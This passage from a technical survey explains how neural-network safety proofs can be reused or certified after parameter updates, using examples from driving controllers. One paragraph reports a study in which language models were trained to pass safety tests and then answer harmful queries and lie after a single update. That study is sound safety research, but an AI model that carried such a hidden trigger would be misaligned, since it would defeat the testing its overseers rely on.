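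On five ACAS Xu networks with weights changed at random by up to 5%, DeepInc beat Marabou, the solver it extends, in 81% of cases and roughly halved the total time. Between 86% and 89% of the contradictions from the old proofs still held, with no clear decline as the changes grew from 0.1% to 5%.

DeepInc was about 42 times as fast when the networks violated the criterion but only about 1.6 times as fast when they satisfied it, a difference the average doesn't show. A known violation is easy to find again, whereas a proof has to close every leaf. A driving model that passed its last check is in the group with the smaller speedup. No update in these tests changed the answer, so they didn't measure how quickly DeepInc detects that an update has broken a safe network.

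### Verifying a network that keeps learning

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) covers networks that change while in use, like those in the previous section. Its base method divides D into small pieces and computes an output range for each. Finding a good division takes most of the time, so the paper's first way to save time is to keep the old division after an update and recompute only the ranges.

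Wei and Liu's second method avoids even that. They replace each weight with an interval around its current value and compute ranges that hold for every network whose weights lie inside those intervals. As long as the weights stay within their intervals, an update needs no new calculation. Wider intervals last longer but loosen the output ranges, and if they are too wide, the proof fails. Wei and Liu chose intervals reaching five times the largest change in a single step. If every step moved a weight in the same direction, these might last only about five updates, so they propose computing the next set of intervals in the background. If an update changes only the last layer, the verifier can also store the ranges that enter that layer and start from there.

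Proof reuse was tested on a four-layer network with 100 neurons per hidden layer that predicts human motion from nine recent velocity readings. When all weights changed, it cut the average computing time from 11.55 s to 0.43 s, a factor of 27. When only the last layer changed, the time fell from 11.40 s to 0.12 s, a factor of 94. The paper's claimed speed-up of 100 applies only to this easier case.

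None of these runs verified all of D. The methods covered about 93% of it, as did verification from scratch. Even a sound check does not establish the criterion if 7% of the inputs remain unresolved. The car would need other protection in the unresolved part, or the verifier would need more time to keep splitting.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification bounds how far the new network's output can be from the old one's for the same input. If the old network passed with a margin of 0.2 and the new output is never more than 0.2 worse, the new network passes too.

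Bounding each network separately and subtracting the ranges gives a loose bound on the change in output, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. With w = 0.8, the toy controller's command lies in [0.54, 0.80], while the old command lay in [0.7, 1]. From these ranges alone, the loss of braking could be anything from −0.1 to 0.46. But for any given input the loss is 0.2·v, which lies between 0.16 and 0.2.

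A differential verifier keeps that connection by carrying the difference through the layers. Let W and W' be the old and new weights of a layer, and x and x' the values entering it in the two networks. Then

W·x − W'·x' = W·(x − x') + (W − W')·x'.

The first term is the difference from earlier layers, passed through the old weights. The second is the change in this layer's weights, applied to the new values. After a small update both terms are small, even if x and x' range widely. In the toy controller, the largest loss is 0.2, so the new command is at least 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and the update just passes. Changing a to 0.95 as well adds at most 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, which brings the possible loss to 0.24. That exceeds the margin of 0.2, so this method raises the same false alarm as the stored range did.

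*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) implements the idea in a tool called VeryDiff. The tool represents each value as a zonotope, which is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Unlike a plain interval, this captures how values that depend on the same unknown vary together. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for the old network, one for the new and one for the difference, layer by layer. At a ReLU, each network's neuron can be on, off or undecided over the input region, which gives nine combinations. Only three of them add new slack to the difference. If the final bound is too loose, VeryDiff halves the input region and tries again. The method is sound, but Teuber and colleagues do not guarantee that the halving ever ends.

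The tests of VeryDiff compared ACAS Xu networks and classifiers of handwritten digits with versions that had some weights or neurons removed and, in some cases, were then trained further. The task was to prove that the two networks' outputs differ by less than a set amount. VeryDiff completed 150 proofs for ACAS Xu and 352 for the digits, while α,β-CROWN, the competition winner mentioned earlier, completed 121 and 175. On the ACAS Xu problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast. α,β-CROWN found more real differences between the digit networks, 110 compared with VeryDiff's 62. Larger changes to the weights reduce VeryDiff's advantage.

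The method does not help prove that two networks always pick the same top-scoring option, and it slowed such proofs in the tests. Where the old network's two best options are nearly tied, even a small change in the scores might swap them, so a bound on the change cannot prove that the choice stays the same. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits differential verification whatever representation it uses. They instead require agreement only where the old network is confident. If the old network gives its choice a probability of at least 90%, that option's raw score leads every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so the choice stays the same if the lead shrinks by less than that. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such claims and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

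This matters for driving because some planners, including the one that Centaur adapts, pick a top option. That planner chooses from a long list of similar paths, so near-ties must be common, and one path probably rarely gets most of the probability. Differential verification suits a network that outputs a braking command or a waypoint much better, and its bounds for such a network can also support proofs about the car's motion.

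A more basic difficulty is that manufacturers update driving models to change what they do. A release that teaches the car to brake earlier for cyclists should differ from the old one whenever a cyclist is near, so a proof that the two behave alike would mean the update had failed. The remedy is to bound the difference only in the unsafe direction. For the brake controller, the new command may exceed the old by any amount but fall short of it by at most 0.2. This works when the criterion has one clear unsafe direction, which steering lacks because a swerve either way can hit something.

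### Learned conflicts and the fixed network

The most recent work in this line keeps the parameters fixed. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) observe that verifiers still usually solve each problem independently. Their method records conflicts, which are combinations of on and off ReLUs that the verifier has shown to contain no violation, and skips them when they come up in later problems.

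Finding the largest disturbance that leaves a digit classifier's output unchanged requires verifying the same network many times. For a classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, reusing conflicts cut the average time from 316 s to 234 s, a factor of 1.35. On 491 problems from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking system, reusing conflicts cut the time from 84 s to 44 s, a factor of 1.92.

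Elsaleh and colleagues prove that this reuse is sound for the same network when the set of inputs, the set of unsafe outputs or both get smaller. The proof does not extend to new parameters, as the example with x₅ and x₆ shows. The recorded conflict there would be that x₅ on and x₆ off cannot produce y ≥ 0.3. If an update raises the first weight to 0.8, y can reach 0.32, and a solver that reused the old conflict would skip the case that contains the violation. IVAN and DeepInc avoid this error by using the old proof only as a guide and checking each leaf again with the new parameters. The rechecking takes time, but it makes them sound after an update.

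Even between updates, learned conflicts are only partly useful, because they carry over when D shrinks, but D grows as the fleet encounters new situations. They would still help engineers check one release under many narrower conditions, such as wet roads or low speeds.

For networks that do change, Elsaleh and colleagues cite IVAN and a successor to it, as well as a more recent method by Zhang and colleagues that first searches where a violation seems most likely. They report no method that can re-verify a network with little computation after an arbitrary update, and complexity theory gives little reason to expect one. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same option is coNP-complete, which puts it in the same class of hard problems as verifying a single network. Every known algorithm for such problems can take exponentially long in the worst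 case.

### The distance to a driving planner

UniAD, one of the planners that Fang and colleagues adapted, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network and takes camera images as input. The largest network in the IVAN tests has 9,508 neurons and classifies small images of digits.

The inputs of a camera-based planner are a bigger obstacle than its number of parameters, because they have no compact description. For ACAS Xu, five numbers describe each flight situation, so a proof can cover a whole region of them. Each IVAN proof about an image classifier covers only slight changes to one given picture, as do some of the competition's properties for its largest classifier.

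IVAN and DeepInc are complete for ReLU networks because these networks become linear once each ReLU is fixed as on or off. UniAD and many other current planners use attention layers, which multiply values computed from the input by one another, so splitting on ReLUs does not make them linear. Sound bounds for attention layers exist, but they are looser, and the search is no longer guaranteed to finish.

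Reuse also needs a first proof to start from, so it can't help where full verification was infeasible. Where a first proof existed, reuse sped up verification by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 4 in most of the tests on changed networks that satisfied their criterion. When releases are a few weeks apart, that saving is useful but seldom decisive, since engineers who can verify a network in two days can usually wait two days. In case the old proof slows verification down, they can also run the reused and the fresh verification side by side and take whichever finishes first, which at worst doubles the computing.

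The gap is far wider if verification must finish between camera frames. A verifier that needs 1,000 seconds would have to run nearly 30,000 times as fast to fit into the 35 ms left over in the earlier example. Wei and Liu's best speedup was a factor of 94, for a small network in which only the last layer changed, and it left 7% of the inputs unresolved.

Reuse looks most practical for a small planning or control network behind frozen perception layers, as on Cheng and Yan's car. Some of the updates described earlier already roughly fit this design. Centaur changes only its score decoder, and one variant of the failure-driven fine-tuning changes only the path planner. Engineers could record the range of values entering the adjustable part, verify that part once, and re-check it after each update. The proof would not cover the frozen layers. If they fail to register a pedestrian, the values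 they pass on can still fall within the recorded range, and the verified planner will drive on as if the road were clear.

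## Can a whole range of parameter values be certified in advance?

Proof reuse begins when an update arrives, but engineers can also do the computationally heavy work beforehand. They choose a set of parameter values around θ, prove that every network in the set meets the criterion, and store the set. When training later produces θ', they only have to test whether it lies in this certified parameter region. If it does, they can accept it without a new proof; otherwise, they project it to the nearest point in the region.

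Wei and Liu's weight intervals are a small version of this idea, but they were designed to last only a few updates before the verifier computed new ones. The methods below try to make the region as large as possible and then keep it. The region does not move with the parameters, unlike the range in which P²-TTA clips its updates.

Thorough testing of the old network can't replace such a proof, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) showed for language models in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. They deliberately trained models to pass standard safety tests and then go wrong when updated. A single training step on harmless data made the models answer harmful queries and lie. A model can therefore test well at θ and behave very badly one small step away. Nobody trains driving policies to fail like this, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary updates go wrong.

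### A box around the toy controller

In the toy brake controller, θ = (a, w, u) = (1, 1, 0.5), and the command b = a·ReLU(w·v − u·d) must be at least 0.5 for every input in D. Now let each parameter move by up to α in either direction. Braking is weakest when a and w are as small as possible, u is as large as possible, v is 0.8 and d is 0.2:

(1 − α)·(0.8·(1 − α) − 0.2·(0.5 + α)) = (1 − α)(0.7 − α).

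As in the earlier drift example, this stays at or above 0.5 as long as α is at most about 0.127. The certified region is therefore the box where a and w lie between 0.873 and 1.127 and u lies between 0.373 and 0.627.

An update to w = 0.9 and u = 0.6 falls inside the box, so engineers can accept it without running the controller. Running it would give a lowest command of 0.60. The bad update from the first section, w = 0.7 and u = 0.8, falls outside. Projecting it onto the box means clipping each parameter to its limits, which gives w = 0.873 and u = 0.627 and a lowest command of about 0.57.

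The projection also clips an update that only lowers w to 0.8, although the resulting controller would be safe, with a lowest command of 0.54. The box has to exclude w = 0.8 because it allows a and u to take their worst values together, which would lower the command to 0.45.

Engineers can choose a different box. If they freeze a, then w and u can each move by up to 0.2, and the update to w = 0.8 passes. They could also look for the box with the largest volume, but it may not leave room for the updates they want. In this example, a can move by up to 0.110, w by 0.086 and u by 0.346. This box has about 60% more volume than the one with equal sides, but it no longer contains w = 0.9. It is longest in the u direction because u is multiplied by a gap of at most 0.2 and so has little effect on the command.

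### Finding a region for a real network

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, turned this idea into a general method. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected set T of parameter values that contains the current θ and satisfies the following condition:

for every θ' in T, the expected value of φ(θ', x, y) is at most δ.

Here φ scores the network's output for input x against the correct answer y, with lower scores being better, and the expectation is taken over the inputs the network will receive. In the experiments, φ counts mistakes, so δ = 0.1 means that every network in T gets at least 90% of answers right. This limits how often a network fails but not which inputs it fails on, so the failures could include every input with a pedestrian at night.

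The set that contains only θ satisfies the definition but permits no updates, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest T. They restrict the search to boxes, which have a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, because searching over every possible shape is intractable. Interval bound propagation works here too, with ranges for the parameters instead of the inputs. For each example in a data set, it bounds the worst score that any network in the box could get. The average of these bounds is an upper bound on the average score of every network in the box. The calculation takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary run of the network.

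The search for the box tries to maximise

size of T + λ·(δ − average worst score).

The multiplier λ penalizes exceeding the limit. The method alternates between adjusting the sides of the box to increase the total and updating λ. While the average worst score exceeds δ, λ rises, which favors a smaller box. Once the box is within the limit, λ falls and the box can grow again. The search uses the probability of the correct answer instead of a count of mistakes, because a tiny parameter change usually changes no answers and so the count provides no gradient. The search may also stop slightly outside the limit. The final step therefore recomputes the bound with the real count of mistakes, and only that result serves as the certificate.

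In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that best allowed the network to learn its next task appeared early. The later steps seemed to gain volume from weights that hardly affect the output, as with u in the toy controller, and to leave very little room for the weights that the next task needed. The method therefore saves boxes at intervals and certifies each one, so that the next round of training can use whichever suits it best.

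When a network learns several tasks in turn, the method computes a box for each and keeps their intersection. If one requirement allows w between 0.873 and 1.127 and another allows 0.95 to 1.30, both hold when w is between 0.95 and 1.127. If a driving model's set of relevant inputs D keeps growing, engineers could certify a box for the new situations alone and intersect it with the old one. But each intersection either leaves the box the same size or shrinks it, so after enough rounds the model may hardly be able to learn. Engineers who keep some of the old data can instead compute a new box for all the tasks around the current parameters.

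### How much learning the box allows

An earlier method, InterContiNet, trains networks inside nested boxes (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, 2022). It first trains the centre of the box in the ordinary way, then shrinks the sides until even the worst network inside keeps a chosen share of the correct answers. In one run on small pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. With the share set at 95%, later training could not lower that accuracy below 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%.

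Actual accuracy stayed well above the level the box guaranteed. Even with the share set at 5%, accuracy on the first task remained above 90% throughout, but nothing ruled out a later collapse.

The restriction can lower accuracy. On five successive tasks with small colour photographs, InterContiNet averaged 72.6% accuracy when given the task's identity. Learning without forgetting, which trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs but provides no guarantees, reached 93.0%.

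Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that InterContiNet's boxes tend to collapse, leaving no room to learn, and that its learning rate needs careful tuning. On two tasks with handwritten digits, their method took 43 seconds, including 13 for the region, while InterContiNet took 70 and ordinary training took 16. Their method was generally about as accurate as methods that offer no guarantee, and its certificates were conservative but not trivial.

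The same paper reports a much less encouraging result from another digit experiment, in which the network had to learn a second pair of digits and tell all four apart without being told which pair an image came from. With its weights kept inside a region computed in the standard way, its accuracy on the second task was only 20%. Freezing some of the weights that mattered for the first task raised this to at most 39%. When the researchers used examples from the second task to choose which weights could move, and froze the other 82.5%, average accuracy rose to 73%, but results varied widely between runs.

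Manufacturers preparing a release often have such examples because they know what the next round of training will cover, such as cyclists at roundabouts. They can use the examples to shape the region before they freeze it. A car that adapts to unexpected fog during a journey has no examples of the fog in advance, so it would be limited to the parameter changes that the standard region allows.

Normalization layers are another problem for adaptation on the road. InterContiNet excludes batch normalization, which relies on running estimates of the mean and spread. If these estimates keep changing with the data, their values can't be known in advance, so the output can't be bounded. A box could include the learned scales and shifts that P²-TTA adjusts, since these are ordinary parameters, but the mean and spread would have to stay fixed, or the network would need another kind of normalization.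 Wołczyk and colleagues suggest both options but had not tried them.

### From a data set to the road

The certificate comes from a finite data set, whereas the criterion concerns all the inputs the network will meet. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the difference. For scores between 0 and 1 and a sample of N independent examples, the true average is, with a confidence of at least 1 − β, no more than

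sample average + √(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

With 10,000 examples and 99.9% confidence, the correction is √(6.908/20,000), or about 0.019. If the worst network in the box gets at least 95% of the sample right, engineers can claim about 93.1% accuracy on the road.

A single correction covers every network in the box. Each example contributes its worst score anywhere in the box, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of these scores across examples. No network in the box can have a higher true average score than the true average of these worst scores. The car can switch between thousands of versions an hour without lowering the 99.9% confidence, as long as they all stay inside the box. Testing each version separately would require dividing the permitted risk of error among them.

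This works only if the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs on the road. Ten thousand consecutive video frames carry far less information than ten thousand independent scenes. Engineers would have good reasons to fill the sample with difficult scenes, but its distribution would then no longer match the one on the road.

The box must also be fixed before anyone looks at the sample. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, points out that the inequality holds for parameters chosen beforehand but fails for parameters selected by training on the same data. For instance, a network that has memorised its training answers scores perfectly on them even if it does badly on other data.

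Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that the evaluation data should be held out from training, but their published algorithm for successive tasks trains the network and computes the region on the same data set. Both the network and the region then fit that sample unusually well, which probably makes the measured average too favourable, and adding 0.019 does not correct for this. The certificate is still a proof about that data set, but it is not yet a 99.9% guarantee about new inputs.

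This problem is easy to fix when data are plentiful. Engineers train the network and search for the box with one sample, then compute the certificate on a second sample not used in either step. If they save ten boxes to choose among later, ln(1/β) becomes ln(10/β), and the correction rises only from 0.019 to 0.0215.

Two of the researchers, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), have since studied how to get a guarantee from the training data itself. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, they compute how far the trained parameters could move if someone swapped some of the training examples, and use this to bound the expected difference between performance on the training data and on new data. The bound applies to an average over possible training sets, so it is less informative about the one network in the car than a separate sample would be. They tested the method on networks no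 larger than a classification layer on top of a language model.

Whichever sample is used, Hoeffding's correction is too large to certify limits on very rare events. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 3.5 million independent examples. A correction of that size could support a claim that the model recognises at least 98% of brake lights, but not a limit of one fatal accident in 10⁹ hours.

### Forbidden actions in SafeAdapt

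A certified region can also support an output limit that must hold for every input. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for policies that learn by trial and error from rewards. It aims to keep the policy itself safe, without a filter that overrides its actions as it runs, because a filter can hide that the policy no longer behaves safely on its own.

The method first labels unsafe actions. A function U(s, a) equals 1 if taking action a in state s could lead directly to an unsafe state, and 0 otherwise. A state is critical if at least one of its actions has the label 1. The policy meets the criterion if its top-scoring action is safe in every critical state. Engineers do not need to know exactly how the environment behaves, as long as they can specify which actions are forbidden in which states.

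To search for a box, the method again needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters. SafeAdapt uses the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has m safe actions and their total probability is above m/(1 + m), the most probable action must be safe, because at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(1 + m) and the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions out of four, the threshold is 0.75.

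Below the threshold, the total probability of the safe actions can rise even as the policy switches to an unsafe one. Suppose two actions are safe and one is unsafe, so the threshold is 2/3. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40, the total is 0.60 and the policy chooses a safe action. If the probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the total rises to 0.61, but the unsafe action is now the most probable. Training only to raise the total could therefore make a policy less safe, which is why the method requires the threshold.

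Let M be the largest number of safe actions in any critical state. The theorem guarantees that every policy in the box chooses a safe action in every critical state if the total exceeds M/(1 + M) for all of those policies and states. The method clips the parameters back into the box after each training step, so the guarantee holds for every intermediate version as well as the final one.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

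- There are finitely many states and actions, so the method can list every critical state.
- Every critical state has at least one safe action.
- The starting policy already exceeds the threshold in every critical state.
- In use, the policy always takes its top-scoring action.

The second assumption allows labels that cover only the next step to ensure safety over a whole journey. A safe action never leads directly to an unsafe state, and every state it can lead to has a safe action available.

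Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the policy must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. It first learns one arrangement of holes and then adapts to another. The researchers compared SafeAdapt with unconstrained training and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task but sets no hard limit. The averages over ten runs on a 4 × 4 grid were:

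| Method of adaptation | Safe choices in critical states, old lake | Safe trajectories, old lake | Goal reached, old lake | Goal reached, new lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A policy that chooses safely in 88% of critical states can still fail, because one wrong choice on its route is enough. Nine of the ten unconstrained policies fell into a hole on the old lake. A driving policy with good average accuracy can fail in the same way, which is a reason to prefer a guarantee for every listed state where one is possible.

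The benefit was smaller in the second test environment, Poisoned Apple. After adaptation, policies from the two methods without a guarantee chose safe actions in 93% of critical states, but every trajectory on the old task was still safe. The unsafe choices were apparently in states the policies never reached.

### Where the guarantee stops

SafeAdapt protects behaviour on the old task only. In Frozen Lake, the guarantee covers the old holes, and the policy has to discover the new ones by trial and error. For a driving model, an update cannot break the criterion in situations on the original list, but the guarantee does not cover a new type of junction until the list includes it. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes a different approach, which re-certifies only the affected part of the state space when new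 unsafe states appear.

The fourth assumption also excludes learning by trial and error on the road, because a policy of this kind picks actions at random, according to their probabilities, while it learns. If the safe actions have a total probability of 0.76, they meet a threshold of 0.75, but the policy still has a 24% chance of choosing an unsafe action at each such step.

Frozen Lake is also easier because the input includes a label for the current task, so the network can learn one behaviour for the old lake and another for the new one. A car gets no signal that it has returned to a situation from its original list. Poisoned Apple has no task label either, but SafeAdapt still kept every critical choice safe there and matched unconstrained training on the new task.

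Listing all the critical states becomes infeasible as the number of quantities describing them grows. The following-distance rule depends on two speeds and a gap, so with 100 values for each, a computer could check all million combinations. Ten quantities with 20 values each give about 10¹³ states, and there are far too many possible camera images to list. A list also leaves out the values between its entries. To cover those, the verifier would have to pass ranges of inputs through the network together with the ranges of parameters, as in the toy calculation, and the bounds would become looser.

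The rule that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use to multiply ranges is fast for large matrices but slightly overestimates the result each time, which makes the bounds loose even for a small network. For the toy controller, which has just two layers and three parameters, the rule certifies a movement of only 0.087 per parameter instead of 0.127. The excess builds up from layer to layer. Because changes in the early layers pass through all the later ones, the search allows the early parameters of a deep network almost no movement.

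These experiments used either small networks or larger ones in which only a small part could change. The Frozen Lake policy has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 5,600 parameters, compared with 131.8 million in UniAD. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues worked with much larger models for photographs and text, but certified changes only to the classifier on top.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the region contains a good policy, as Anisimov and colleagues explicitly state. On their largest lake, an 8 × 8 grid, SafeAdapt reached the new goal in 88% of runs, while both other methods reached it every time. (That percentage fits seven runs out of eight, although the table gives the number of runs as ten.) The drop is modest, but the task is very simple. If the safe region contains no good policy for a new situation, engineers have to look outside it and verify the result from scratch.

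### The nearest work on vehicles

Wołczyk and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a car that learns to drive in summer and must not forget how to handle snow. The two later papers on regions also mention self-driving, but none of the three papers tests a driving policy.

An older line of work comes closer. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) uses a model of the vehicle's motion to certify families of controllers. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so within each piece its command is K·x + c, where x is the vehicle's state and K and c are fixed. The method divides the possible states into cells and the possible values of K and c into groups. For each cell and group, it computes every state the vehicle could reach in one step. It forbids a group in any cell where that group can lead to an obstacle, and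 a cell with no permitted group cannot be a safe starting point.

During training, a projection adjusts the network's weights so that K and c always belong to a permitted group. Any later version trained under the same projection keeps the vehicle clear of the obstacles, so the guarantee covers the vehicle's motion and not just single outputs. The guarantee does not extend to reaching the goal, which needs a separate check. Sun and Shoukry tested the method in simulation and on a real robotic vehicle. Their setting has fixed, known obstacles and a known state, whereas a car in traffic must estimate its surroundings and share the road with other drivers.

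Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, studied driving policies in a simulator. They gave each policy a probability distribution over its weights and estimated the chance that the car would stay safe for a limited time in a given scenario. Because this estimate averages over the weights, a result of 99% could mean that the car crashes every time with a few particular weight settings. The estimate would therefore not justify accepting every update from the distribution.

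Certified regions remain attractive for driving because almost all the work happens in advance. Checking the 30,208 parameters that P²-TTA adjusts in UniAD would take two comparisons each, a negligible part of the 35 ms left over in the earlier timing example. Obtaining a useful region is the hard part. Centaur, which changes only its score decoder, looks like a reasonable candidate for this approach.

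SafeAdapt's threshold would suit Centaur's planner badly, however. If 8,000 of the planner's 8,192 paths are safe, the threshold requires those paths together to have more than 99.98% of the total probability. Engineers could avoid the threshold by showing that some safe path always scores higher than every unsafe one. But near-ties are as much of a problem here as in differential verification, because the region would have to be so small that no update inside it could make an unsafe path score higher than a nearly identical safe one.

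## When does a proof about the car's motion survive a parameter change?

Suppose a car approaches a stopped lorry at 20 m/s, and a verifier has proved that its policy brakes at 4 m/s² or harder whenever the gap is below 40 m. The car can still crash, because stopping from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 50 m. If the policy starts braking at 40 m, at exactly 4 m/s², the car hits the lorry at about 9 m/s. The limit was wrong even though every command satisfied it, because whoever wrote it had not worked out where the car would be a few seconds later. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, point out that network verifiers check whatever properties a human designer specifies, and that determining which properties make a controller safe requires a model of the motion.

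A proof about motion needs a model of how the car moves and of what other road users may do. The car's model is a function f that takes the current state x, such as position and speed, and the action a, and gives the next state. The behaviour of other road users can be modelled as fixed limits or as probabilities. The proof must also cover sensing error.

Sensing is probably the hardest of these to model. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) studied an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. Following earlier work, they replaced the camera with a generative network that produces an 8 × 16 pixel greyscale image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing variation in the surroundings. The proof covers every image this network can produce, but a real camera may produce others.

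An update doesn't change the car's mechanics, but new perception layers make different errors, and pedestrians may respond differently if the car drives differently.

### Reachable sets

The reachable set contains every state the car can enter from a given set of starting states. If it includes no unsafe state, the car is safe. To compute the set, a verifier takes the range of starting states, bounds the commands the policy can give there, passes both through f, and repeats from the resulting range.

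Each step slightly overestimates the range, and the excess carries over into the next. A controller that acts more often usually drives better, but it needs more steps per second of driving, so the verifier can prove safety only for a smaller area. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid this by treating the control as continuous. They divide the states into cells, and for each cell they fit a linear formula to the network's steering command and add a band wide enough to contain every command the network gives in that cell. They then work out which cells can lead to which others and follow these links until they find no new cells, so the result covers a drive of any length.

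The proof assumes a fixed network, but it also holds for any updated network whose commands stay inside the same bands, because the calculation uses only the formulas and the bands. Engineers could store the bands and test each new network against them. Wider bands would admit more updates but also enlarge the reachable set.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety for an unlimited time without computing where the car goes. It is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

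- B is at most zero in every starting state;
- B is above zero in every unsafe state;
- from every state where B is at most zero, the policy leads to a next state where B is again at most zero.

A car that starts with B at or below zero therefore keeps it there at every step and never enters an unsafe state. Many definitions use a slightly stronger third condition, which requires the next value of B to be at most λ·B(x) for some λ between 0 and 1.

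For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, B can be the stopping distance minus the gap. If the car can always brake at 4 m/s², then B = v²/8 − d, where v is the speed and d is the gap. B is positive whenever the car reaches the obstacle while still moving.

The policy appears only in the third condition. After an update, the first two still hold, and engineers only have to check the third.

Finding a suitable B is difficult when the state has many variables. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. However, their method requires a monotone system, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any part of the next state. A car that brakes harder as it gets closer to something ahead is not monotone, because moving it forward lowers its next speed. The paper mentions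 that a larger monotone system can represent non-monotone ones, but this requires extra variables.

Alavi and colleagues also distinguish robust certificates, which must hold for every disturbance, from control certificates, which only require that a safe action exist in each state. A control certificate therefore doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, and it can support a monitor that works downstream of any policy.

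### How much the policy may change

Let π be the old policy and π' the new one. Suppose that in every state where B is at most zero:

- the old policy leads to a next state where B is at most −m;
- changing the action by one unit changes the next value of B by at most L;
- the new policy's action differs from the old one by at most ε.

One step under the new policy then gives

B(f(x, π'(x))) ≤ B(f(x, π(x))) + L·ε ≤ −m + L·ε.

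If L·ε ≤ m, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the third condition still holds and the old certificate also proves the new policy safe. With m = 0.10 and L = 0.4, ε can be as large as 0.10/0.4 = 0.25 m/s².

These values roughly match the stopping-distance certificate for a car at 16 m/s that chooses an action ten times a second. If the obstacle is 32 m away, B is zero. The old policy brakes at 4.25 m/s², and 0.1 s later B is about −0.10, so the car has 10 cm to spare. A new policy that brakes at 4.0 m/s² gives a B of exactly zero and just passes. At 3.9 m/s², B rises to 0.04 and the certificate fails. The failure may be a false alarm, since the car might still stop in time by braking harder later.

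At 4 m/s, the same extra braking leaves a margin of only about 0.024, but L also falls, to about 0.095, so ε may still be 0.25. Combining the smallest margin at any speed with the largest L would give an ε of 0.06 or less, so checking the condition separately for each range of speeds allows a larger ε. As with the toy brake controller, the limit applies only to changes that weaken braking.

The limit ε has to hold in every state where B is at most zero, including states the car almost never visits. Differential verification can prove such a limit. In *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, Shamrai (2025) derives one for networks shrunk by removing weights, directly from the size of the change in each layer. Shamrai notes that this limit applies to single commands and not yet to safety along a trajectory. The margin m and the sensitivity L could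 be used to extend it to trajectories.

Small updates can add up here, as they did under P²-TTA's moving average. Five changes of 0.1 m/s² in the same direction would total 0.5 m/s², twice the allowance. Engineers should therefore compare every release with the policy they certified, or measure m again each time.

Errors in the model also reduce the margin. If a wet road or a heavy load can raise the next value of B by up to w, the condition becomes L·ε + w ≤ m. With w = 0.04, the largest allowed ε falls from 0.25 to 0.15 m/s². Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, estimate such disturbances while a robot is moving and put a statistical limit on the estimate's error. Their controller is conservative while that limit is wide and becomes less so as data arrive. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the model and the trajectory change smoothly.

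The ordinary definition of a barrier certificate guarantees no margin, because it allows a state with B = 0 to lead to another with B = 0. Engineers who expect to update the policy have to require a positive margin m when they first construct the certificate.

If an update fails the check, developers can search for a new certificate. Alavi and colleagues cite a standard theorem that a safe system always has one, although it may be hard to find. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) describes using this kind of search to decide whether to accept a retrained controller, with certificates of stability or performance instead of barrier certificates. An optimiser holds the new controller fixed and looks for a certificate. If it finds none, training can resume with a penalty on the remaining violation, though this isn't guaranteed to succeed.

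### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

A certificate can also fail because the surroundings change. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (November 2026) deals with a box-shaped obstacle that appears after deployment. The policy and the certificate are both neural networks, and the old certificate was never trained to be positive inside the new obstacle.

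The method draws a larger box around the obstacle and leaves the policy and the certificate unchanged outside it. Inside, it tries up to three repairs:

1. It keeps the policy and most of the certificate network, and looks for new weights for the certificate's last layer. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The conditions must hold at the points of a grid, with enough margin to cover the points in between.
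2. If no such weights exist, it also adjusts the policy inside the box, in whichever direction reduces the total violation, and solves the linear program again after each adjustment.
3. If that takes too long, it retrains both networks for the box alone.

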